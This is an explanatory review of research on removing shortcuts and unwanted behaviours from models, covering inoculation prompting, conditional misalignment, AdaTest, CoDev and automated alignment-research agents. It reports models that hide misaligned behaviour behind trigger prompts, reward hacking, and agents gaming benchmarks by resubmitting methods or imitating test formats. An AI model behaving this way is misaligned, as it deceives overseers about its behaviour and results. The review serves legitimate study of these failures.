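Tan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model, to answer in German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers only. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German as Bob too. When the training prompt was "You are Alice" or explicitly asked for German, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" did not stop German from spreading to other prompts. The prompt worked only after the model had learned to associate it with German, which is good evidence for the explanation. A similar experiment with Spanish and capital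 letters gave less consistent results, because one of the two names had a weaker effect than the instruction it replaced.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers that a model had written while instructed to love owls. Without an inoculation prompt, this raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favorite animal from about 10% to 25%. An inoculation prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. A prompt about hating owls should make a love of owls more surprising, so the effect seems to depend partly on the word "owl".

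*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also cites work that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training. Having a fixed prompt can't fully explain the ambiance results, since the prompts about food and shoe size were also fixed.

### Code, flattery and harassment

Wichers and colleagues tested three other behaviors, with the following correlations between elicitation and inoculation.

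| Behavior in the training data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring reviews by ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Harassing replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Code that works only on the given test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with the user's math | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |

In the coding experiments, every training solution returned the value that the visible test expected. With two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen 2 7B still solved more problems correctly after training than before. None of these prompts had made the model write such code before training, so a developer who kept only prompts that elicited it would have rejected them all. The prompts may have made the flawed code more probable, but not probable enough to appear in the model's answers.

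In the math task, the prompt's wording mattered a lot. The user's solution was always correct in the training data, so the model learned to agree even when the user was wrong. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to give praise reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. Inoculation can thus be quite specific, and describing a related behavior may not correct the intended one.

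In the Reddit experiment, four of five prompts reduced harassment compared with ordinary training and a corrective instruction at test time. The exception asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API". The untrained model may also refuse a prompt that requests harmful behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted behavior, and suggests refusals as a possible reason. The best of ten rephrasings asked the model to play a villainous advisor.

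An instruction can also suppress something the developer wants to keep. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training prevented the model from becoming brief and preserved nearly all the playfulness. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, since playful answers tend to be empathetic. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly when the model learns to predict the prompts as well as the answers.

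Preliminary experiments with code and Reddit replies also suggested that longer training weakens the protection. One possible reason is that training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction.

### Removed or made conditional

A model can stop using a shortcut by default but still use it when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. They trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without a system prompt, the models rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions, but they readily did so when told "You are evil". The prompt "You write secure code" also brought back some misaligned answers, even though the training code was insecure.

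The ambiance experiment gave a similar result. When Wichers and colleagues restored, at test time, an instruction to rely on ambiance, the inoculated model's accuracy on the reversed reviews fell, which they interpret as increased reliance on the shortcut. Telling the model that scores could range from 0 to 4 "regardless of category" slightly improved accuracy, so in this case a prompt against the shortcut did not trigger it.

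A model that uses a shortcut on request may only be following instructions, so its response should be compared with the untrained model's response to the same request. Africa and Holmes report this baseline for the coding task, using newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of solutions that work only on the given test.

| Model | Ordinary training, no request | Inoculated, no request | Untrained, with request | Inoculated, with request |
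|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3 | 4.9 | 31.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5 | 5.3 | 96.9 | 80.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1 | 5.7 | 40.1 | 80.9 |

Inoculation almost eliminated the behavior by default, but this version also mixed in clean examples, which may explain part of the drop. When asked, the inoculated Qwen and OLMo models wrote such code about twice as often as the untrained ones, so they had learned the behavior and the prompt brought it out. The Gemma result is weak evidence because the untrained model nearly always complied. Results on the other two tasks replicated less well. For OLMo, inoculation left agreement with wrong answers almost unchanged (14.9% and 14.7%) and raised the harassment score from 8.8 to 20.3 out of 100.

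It is hard to predict which prompts will bring a behavior back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that can make them identify as Hitler. The inoculation prompt asked for answers that "a well-known 20th-century person might have given". No model identified as Hitler without a prompt or when the instruction lacked "well-known" or "20th-century". With the full instruction, the rate of identifying as Hitler was 90%.

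In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict such triggers. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For each prompt they tested, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state during training. The similarity between the two states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. In a second task, where the inoculated behavior was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These results show that reading a prompt is a poor way to judge whether it will act as a trigger, but they do not show that the internal state causes the behavior.

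Inoculating earlier in training did not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation before the final stages of training, using a special "quarantine" token. Misalignment on familiar questions was 0.21 by default, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox.

One remedy is to teach the model when the instruction does not apply. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated prompts, and prompts that negate the inoculation instruction. Africa and Holmes used this method as their baseline in the coding comparison, and the full request still worked there.

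Africa and Holmes propose replacing the instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They train the token to stand for the unwanted behavior, use it as the inoculation prompt, and remove it before deployment. For a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, the English instruction then produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after inoculation in English. On the coding task, requests still worked 73.7% of the time for Gemma. They conclude that the token hides the behavior without deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could search for prompts that recovered much of it in Gemma and OLMo, though not in Qwen.

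Whether conditional reliance is acceptable depends on who writes the prompts. If a company runs a review classifier with one fixed prompt, it can test that prompt and may not need to remove the shortcut completely. A chatbot's users write their own prompts, so the developer cannot test them all.

### Use in reinforcement learning

Both 2025 papers trained models on existing answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead writes its own answers and receives rewards for them, so asking for a shortcut during training also makes the model use it more often. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training task when the prompt pointed to it, but almost never did at test time without that instruction. The paper describes the behavior as "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized", which matches the conditional pattern found after fine-tuning.

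Developers can use different prompts for generating answers and for training on them, to avoid encouraging the shortcut while the model writes. Africa and Holmes describe a method called recontextualization, in which the model writes answers to prompts that discourage misbehavior but trains on those answers with prompts that permit it.

Inoculation is sometimes used to keep one bad behavior from leading to others. The prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describe exploiting flawed tests as aligned behavior that helps developers find the flaws. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored. This evidence concerns loopholes and misalignment,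 so it does not show how well the method would work in reinforcement learning against a correlation such as the one with ambiance.

### Consistency training on the same reviews

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used the ambiance task to test a different correction. They took models that had already learned the shortcut and trained them to give consistent outputs, without using correct labels. One method keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one when asked to reason step by step or to use another format, then trains the model on the remaining answers.

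Across seven such methods, reliance on ambiance fell in 50% of 173 runs, so the methods had no systematic effect, perhaps because a model that gives every review with ambiance a high score is already consistent.

Two of the methods train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. Matching the model's outputs reduced reliance on the cue in 14 of 20 runs, and average reliance across all runs fell by 13.2 points. Matching its internal activations reduced reliance in 6 of 20 runs, and average reliance rose by 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant, since a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about one time in nine.

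Matching outputs may also have damaged the models. Across all the behaviors Africa and Mani studied, models trained this way averaged 25.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the methods that train on a model's own answers. A model that can no longer judge reviews properly may follow the ambiance cue less often, so a drop in measured reliance does not necessarily mean the model has learned to judge sentiment.

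## Loops of testing and fixing with people and language models

A correction can fix the failure it targets and still cause errors elsewhere. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, report that commercial sentiment classifiers labeled neutral statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative. When Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on tests for this problem, it began to label even strong opinions about immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. The classifier had replaced one shortcut with another, and a test set of only neutral statements would have missed the new one. Their system, AdaTest, therefore looks for new failures after every fix.

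### AdaTest

AdaTest divides the work between a language model, which is quick at writing sentences, and a person, who is quick at judging them.

1. The person starts a topic, such as immigration, with a few tests. A test is a sentence with an expectation, for example that the classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative.
2. The program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 more.
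3. The classifier labels the new sentences, and the program ranks them by how badly it fails.
4. The person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. "I'm tired of being silenced" is not valid, because that sentence really is negative.
5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the suggestions move towards sentences that are both relevant and hard.
6. After enough failures, the person fine-tunes the classifier on an equal mix of tests and original training data, then starts testing again.

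The topic names describe failures, and the tests under them give concrete examples. Step 5 matters because the first suggestions often reveal no failures. One user was looking for complaints that a classifier mistook for praise. The classifier gave "This is not good" a 0 probability of being positive. Over several rounds, the suggestions led to "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28) and then "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94).

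Ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool in which testers write sentence templates. Another 24 people, who had no technical training, looked for harmless political statements that a toxicity filter flagged. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote the sentences themselves, but they always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice multiplied their rate by at most 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

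To test the repairs, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on six topics in each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and detecting duplicate questions on Quora. AdaTest produced an average of 42 tests per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment, over roughly three or four rounds. The comparison model trained on 50 CheckList examples per topic. The table gives accuracy in percent. PAWS and DynaSent are harder tests from other sources.

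| Test | Before | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Questions, PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

AdaTest improved performance on both harder tests and lowered scores on the ordinary ones by about one point, though 53.8% on a two-way task is still close to guessing. CheckList data made performance on PAWS much worse. Using up to 500 examples per topic gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

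Ribeiro and Lundberg also counted how many topics in an existing CheckList test suite crossed a 20% error rate. On the question task, AdaTest repaired 11 topics and broke none. Models trained only on the first round of AdaTest data tended to break other topics, as the CheckList models did. Comparing the first round with the full loop is the most useful way to judge the loop, because both sets of tests came from the same tool and differed mainly in whether anyone had tested the fix.

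One topic in the question task trained the model to treat becoming "more patient" and becoming "less irritable" as the same request. Later rounds of testing showed that the model then also marked "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. It had apparently learned to match "more" with "less" regardless of the words that followed.

A software team had a similar experience with a classifier that finds tasks in emails. Training on "the experiment will be run next week" taught it to recognize tasks in the passive voice, but it then marked "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task too. The team found and fixed this error in the next round. After about three hours of one team member's work, the classifier's F1 scores on two new datasets were 77.3 and 76.5, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 for the team's earlier attempt to fix it with GPT-3 data.

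A later version, AdaTest++, gives the person more support. According to *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), it displays the tree of topics, suggests new topics separately from new tests, and adds a "Not sure" button for judging an output. In one audit, a user exploring professions opened a subtopic for sanitation work, where the classifier wrongly labeled four of six tests negative. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) credits the tool with drawing on people's ability to organize what they see and test hypotheses about it.

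### Several people, several concepts

AdaTest does not specifically check whether a fix for one topic conflicts with a fix for another. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) addresses this with CoDev, in which each user teaches the model one concept. A concept is a set of inputs and the behavior the user wants for them, such as "religion does not connote sentiment". If a user only adds neutral sentences with religious words, the model may learn that all such sentences are neutral and misclassify "I love Islam".

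CoDev trains two models. A small local model learns only the user's concept, from a few labeled examples. The global model learns the original task and all the concepts. GPT-3 then writes new sentences, starting from examples on which the two models disagree. With $\hat{f}$ as the global model and $\hat{f}_i$ as the local model for concept $i$, an example $x$ enters the prompt with probability

$$P(x) \propto |\hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}_i(x)|$$

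The user labels the new sentences or rejects those outside the concept. Each label in an area of disagreement corrects at least one of the models. The process ends when CoDev no longer finds disagreements. Since the two models can make the same error, CoDev also shows the user some sentences on which they agree, though fewer over time.

Khani and Ribeiro use a linear example to show why the local and global models disagree. Inputs have three features, and each model takes the smallest weights that fit its data. The concept has one example, $(1, 1, 0)$ with the value 2, so the local model's weights are $(1, 1, 0)$. The original data consists of $(0, 1, 1)$, also with the value 2. The global model fits both examples, so its weights are $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$. For the input $(0, 0, 1)$, the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts $\tfrac{2}{3}$, although each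 fits all the data it has seen. If the user says that 0 is right, the global weights become $(0, 2, 0)$. If the user gives another value, the local model has to change.

When someone adds a concept, CoDev compares the updated global model with the local models of all earlier concepts and collects labels only where they newly disagree. This is similar to how software developers rerun old tests after changing a program. CoDev treats the original model as one more user, so the same check also protects the original task.

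Khani and Ribeiro took concepts that AdaTest had supposedly fixed and found about five more kinds of bug in each. They also measured interference on two pairs of concepts. For each pair, they compared a model trained on the first concept with one trained on both, and labeled 50 sentences on which the models gave different answers. The table shows how many of these answers were broken or fixed by training on the second concept. The remaining sentences were invalid, unclear or outside the concept.

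| Relation of the two concepts | Broken, CoDev | Broken, AdaTest | Fixed, CoDev | Fixed, AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to conflict | 7 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Similar | 9 | 18 | 20 | 18 |

The 24 broken answers may be consistent with AdaTest's record of breaking no topics. That record was based on a fixed suite and counted a topic as broken only if its error rate crossed 20%, so the tests could miss damage that a search aimed at disagreements would find. The comparison covers only two pairs and counts 50 changed answers without giving the total number that changed. CoDev also seems to have started from AdaTest's data, in which case it had more labels to learn from.

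Khani and Ribeiro tested spurious reliance more directly in a controlled experiment. They started with ten Amazon reviews that mentioned "battery life" or "my skin", in which every battery review was positive and every skin review negative. Adding more reviews with the same bias raised accuracy on biased reviews from 86.7% to 98.6%, but lowered it on all battery and skin reviews from 82.6% to 80.7%. With the same number of labels, CoDev reached 94.9% on biased reviews and 94.5% on all battery and skin reviews. These scores are nearly equal, as one would expect if the model no longer used the product as a cue. A second classifier provided the labels, so the result assumes a user who answers consistently and almost always correctly.

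Much of this benefit probably comes from the new sentences GPT-3 writes. In another experiment, CoDev instead chose examples from an existing pool, and the models learned several concepts at once. Average accuracy was 91.9% on sentence pairs and 88.2% on product reviews, compared with 91.6% and 87.9% when choosing the examples the model was least confident about. Menon and Srivastava also found it hard to improve on uncertainty as a way to choose real examples.

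### Deciding beforehand which groups to fix

AdaTest and CoDev find out whether a fix does harm after people have spent time on it. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, estimate this in advance. They cluster validation examples and take the clusters in which the model makes the most errors. For a cluster $c$, they train a new model $M'$ with extra weight on part of the cluster and compare it with the original model $M$:

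$$\text{GC}(c) = \text{Acc}(M', c_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(M, c_{\text{val}}), \qquad \text{IC}(c) = \text{Acc}(M, D_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(M', D_{\text{val}})$$

Generalization in context (GC) is the gain on other examples from the same cluster. Interference in context (IC) is the loss on the validation data as a whole. A good candidate has a high GC and an IC near or below zero.

The second measure helps detect misleading gains. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, clusters whose examples all had the same label showed an average gain of 13.2 points, but overall accuracy fell by 19.3 points. The model had probably learned to predict the cluster's label more often. He and colleagues instead used clusters based on the model's features, without labels, which showed a gain of only 1.1 points but essentially no interference.

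They rejected the Quora question task because every way of clustering it showed high interference, and a pilot with generated data did not help. The labels seem to be the problem, since more examples cannot teach a distinction that is labeled inconsistently. The dataset treats "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?".

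Twelve people then took one cluster each, two from SST and ten from MNLI. They had 90 minutes to label sentences that GPT-3 wrote in a CoDev-style loop. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | SST, weak clusters | SST, overall | MNLI, weak clusters | MNLI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 93.5 |
| Group DRO on the clusters | 80.4 | 93.5 | 58.6 | 93.5 |
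| Automatic paraphrases | 80.0 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 86.5 |
| Targeted data, all clusters together | 83.0 | 94.3 | 64.9 | 93.6 |

Generating data in the same way from random SST examples lowered accuracy in the weak clusters to 78.9%, so the choice of group mattered. On MNLI, three of the ten clusters stayed the same, although He and colleagues write that every cluster improved. Some clusters are also very small. Several scores are consistent with clusters of fewer than 30 examples, where one answer changes the score by more than three points.

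People named the clusters only after looking at them, for example as pairs with the same meaning but a different tone, so the method does not start from a description. The advance check would work just as well for a group that someone had described. With little effort, it would reject a description like "bee" for mislabeled flies before anyone uses it to correct a model.

The estimate covers harm to performance on the overall data but not on other clusters. The model did better on some clusters when it trained on their data alone. He et al. suggest that patterns can conflict, for example if "American" goes with different sentiments in sentences about technology and sentences about international relations.

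### Automating the researcher

In these three systems, people choose what to test, and they judge each example. More recent agents run nearly the whole loop themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early agent of this kind, which reduces failures such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports tests of such agents on ten failures of small open models.

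| Failure | Behavior to correct | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
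| Deception | Contradicting its own neutral answer under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that the source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | Cases under EU privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
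| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers without knowledge | Science questions |

Only some of these involve a cue that someone could name in a sentence, such as the user's opinion in sycophancy, so the study is better evidence about automating the loop than about correcting spurious reliance.

Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, received a briefing about as long and detailed as one might give a new colleague, which is much more than a sentence like "the model relies on the water". The briefing defined the failure as a specific behavior. For hallucination, the model had to assert only what a source supports and keep a correct verdict under pressure, while remaining useful. The briefing also listed the scored benchmarks, the model's current result on each, and a hint about how to improve it. It prohibited using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and mentioned a hidden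 test without naming it.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

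A rise from 0.577 to 0.8 closes 53% of the gap. The agents maximized the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve.

The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures. Methods chosen using that test also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an audit in which another model invents new scenarios. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The held-out tests change the setting but deliberately keep the same mechanism, so the deception test covers lying under pressure but not lying on instruction.

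The effect of the fixes on other abilities is uncertain. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With 200 questions, the check rejected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so Chen and colleagues say that it rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. However, Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program produced the study, says in a summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The first version of the paper had a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

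For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The two best ideas for deception both train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and they differ mainly in their refinements. Much of the gap may therefore come from the agents' testing and revising. A fairer experiment would give people the same number of attempts, or count only the agents'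 first proposals.

Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help either, as thirty runs with one did about as well as thirty without. This does not show that human ideas are worthless, because agents could abandon the idea they were given, and all agents could read the same literature.

The agents also tried to correct several failures at once. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the system rejected any dataset that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. This extends CoDev's check for interference to whole behaviors. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But the agent had optimized against the same audit, so the score probably overstates how well the correction would generalize.

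### What people still decide

Before the agents began, people chose the ten failures and read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not shown the severity of the misalignment it later investigated after cybersecurity incidents. It then added tests for those behaviors, so the description came after the failure.

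It also matters who writes the tests. In the AdaTest study, people wrote some statements from their own political perspective and others from the opposite one. Raters who held the perspective being expressed accepted statements about twice as often when the writer shared it. A language model that writes tests on behalf of a group could similarly misrepresent the group's views, and its tests might look plausible to everyone outside the group.

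Labels get harder to judge as the loop fixes more errors. Four people tried CoDev in a pilot study, three of them with no knowledge of AI. At first the errors were obvious, as when the global model labeled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative. After five to seven rounds, the remaining disagreements were about sentences whose correct label the users could not determine. Two users may also want different labels for the same sentence, and Khani and Ribeiro offer no way to settle this. Somebody has to choose a policy before more data can resolve such cases.

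Automatic scoring builds these judgments into the benchmarks, where an agent can exploit them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the monitor that detected the cheating was a language model, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

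No system has a reliable rule for when to stop. AdaTest's users stopped when new failures became hard to find, yet CoDev soon found more in the same topics. CoDev stops when its two models agree, though they can agree on a wrong answer. The automated researchers stop when the score levels off or the time runs out, which may happen long before the failure is rare enough to accept. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Whether that is enough depends on what people will use the model for.

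## Telling shortcut removal from general robustness

The automated researchers kept changes that raised a score, and most experiments on spurious reliance similarly judge corrections by worst-group accuracy. But worst-group accuracy can rise even if the description contributes nothing. More training data, a stronger penalty on large parameters, features from a better pretrained network, or balanced data can all help the worst group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that giving classes or groups equal weight matched the best specialized methods of the time. It also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. If a method starts from a description but picks its settings on validation data with true group labels, much of its score may therefore come from those labels.

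### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence that a shortcut is gone comes from changing only the cue. Replacing the lake behind a waterbird with a forest, without altering the bird, should not change the answer of a model that no longer relies on the background. The model must also remain accurate, because one that labels every bird a landbird would pass this test.

A control description shows how much of the gain depends on the description's content. The control names something irrelevant, such as the time of day, and goes through the same procedure, with the same amount of training and the same way of choosing settings. The true description should produce a larger gain than the control.

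Tests unrelated to the cue show whether the model became more robust in general. If accuracy on blurred photographs rises as much as accuracy on waterbirds in forests, the correction probably did not act on the background in particular.

The following numbers are invented. They show what the results might look like for a bird classifier, in percent.

| Measurement | Before | Control description | True description |
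|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on counterexamples | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Predictions that change with the background | 50 | 40 | 12 |
| Accuracy on blurred birds, plain background | 72 | 75 | 75 |

The true description raises accuracy on counterexamples by 30 points. The control description raises it by 15, so only the other 15 points are due to the content of the true description. The other two rows support this. The true description makes predictions much less dependent on the background, while either description raises accuracy on blurred birds by only 3 points.

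The size of the difference also depends on how much the control harms accuracy. If the control had lowered accuracy to 30%, the difference would be 40 points, more than the gain over the original model. The evaluation therefore needs both a comparison with no description and repeated runs. With three runs per condition and a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{6^2/3 + 6^2/3} \approx 4.9$ points, small enough to make a 15-point difference clear but not a 3-point one.

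Few studies provide all three kinds of evidence. Wichers and colleagues used control descriptions, naming food or shoe size in the training prompt, and Murty and colleagues measured the effect of their extra training without any patches.

### When random cues work as well

A control experiment can show that the proposed explanation for a large gain is wrong. Models that answer questions about images often rely on the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others for a given type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by changing how often each answer appears between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points. They use people's attention maps or written explanations to find the relevant regions of an image, then train the model to be more sensitive to those regions.

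Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one control, they reversed the importance scores so that the model learned to attend to the regions people had ignored. In another, they drew new random scores for every pass over the data. The table gives percent accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test set.

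| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made no difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues think the methods work by making the model fit its training data less closely, so that it relies less on which answers were common. Training accuracy did fall, from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. They then tried a penalty that pushes all answer scores towards zero and uses no regions. With this penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy. On a version of the dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

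The relevant regions only slightly affected which parts of the image the models relied on. Even with these regions, the part that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant parts in only 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that experiments of this kind underestimate what such methods can do. Many test questions concern things that are missing from the visual information the model receives, and the regions marked as relevant in training are often wrong. In GQA, another question-answering dataset, matching objects by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. If half the "relevant" objects are irrelevant, the main condition is already close to a control. So a result like Shrestha and colleagues' shows only that the cues did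 not help as applied, and more accurate cues might still help.

### UNMASK

Most methods correct a described cue without first checking that the model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava check first with UNMASK, a system published in August 2026. It writes each candidate cue as a line of code that is true or false for any example, so it needs no further labels to count the cue, confirm that an edit has removed it, or form groups for retraining.

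UNMASK first tests whether cues correlate with labels in the data. It looks for cues that appear with a label more often than chance would explain, using 70% of a sample of 5,000 examples and adjusting for the number of tests. Each cue must also multiply the odds of the label by at least 1.5. UNMASK then repeats the test on the other 30%, which removes most coincidences. It also discards cues that appear in more than 90% of a label's examples, because these may be part of the label's definition.

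UNMASK then tests whether the model relies on the cue, starting with real examples that contain the cue but don't have the label associated with it. If the model predicts that label unusually often for these examples, UNMASK edits the cue out of other examples. It counts the cue as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01. Ravuru and Srivastava also require the effect to have the right direction, but a fall of more than 3 points already implies this. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue.

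By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten MNLI cues and RoBERTa on six. The largest effect came from pairs that share more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 15.0 points. The one cue that neither model measurably used had only 27 distinct test examples, and the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

The edits also change more than the cue. Removing shared words can require rewriting most of a sentence, and UNMASK often removes several cues at once, so the drop is an upper limit on each cue's effect. A control edit that rewrote just as much but kept the cue would help separate the cue's effect from that of the rewriting.

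The sentiment experiment provides a partial control of this kind. In each of two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found ten words or word groups that strongly predicted the label, such as "superb" or "terrible". Thirteen of these cues had enough examples to test, and BERT did not measurably rely on any of them. Replacing the words while keeping the opinion lowered the probability of the associated label by only 0.3 points on average on one dataset and 0.7 on the other, so editing does not always cause a large drop. Correcting BERT for these cues anyway left accuracy on film reviews at about 92% with most methods and gave no consistent improvement on other datasets. This experiment used one model and one training run.

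Ravuru and Srivastava argue that sentiment words are not shortcuts because they express what the label measures. The same argument applies to insults such as "idiot", which UNMASK included among the spurious cues on CivilComments, because insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing them had the largest effect, about 67 points. The test can show that a model uses a feature, but people have to decide whether the model should use it.

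#### What retraining achieved

The best method on HANS was a version of product of experts. A small model sees only the cues and gives probabilities $p_b$. During training, its output is combined with the main model's probabilities $p_m$:

$$p = \text{softmax}(\log p_b + \log p_m)$$

The main model has little left to learn from an example if the cues already give the right label a probability of 0.8, but if they give it only 0.1, the loss is high and the model must learn from other evidence. After training, the main model makes predictions on its own. The version that did best also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label.

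This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 37% on examples where the shared-word rule fails. On examples where the rule works, the published averages imply that it fell from about 99% to 93%, although the paper reports accuracy above 97%. Accuracy on SNLI stayed at about 80%, so the improvement was much larger on HANS, which tests for reliance on the cue, than on this more general test.

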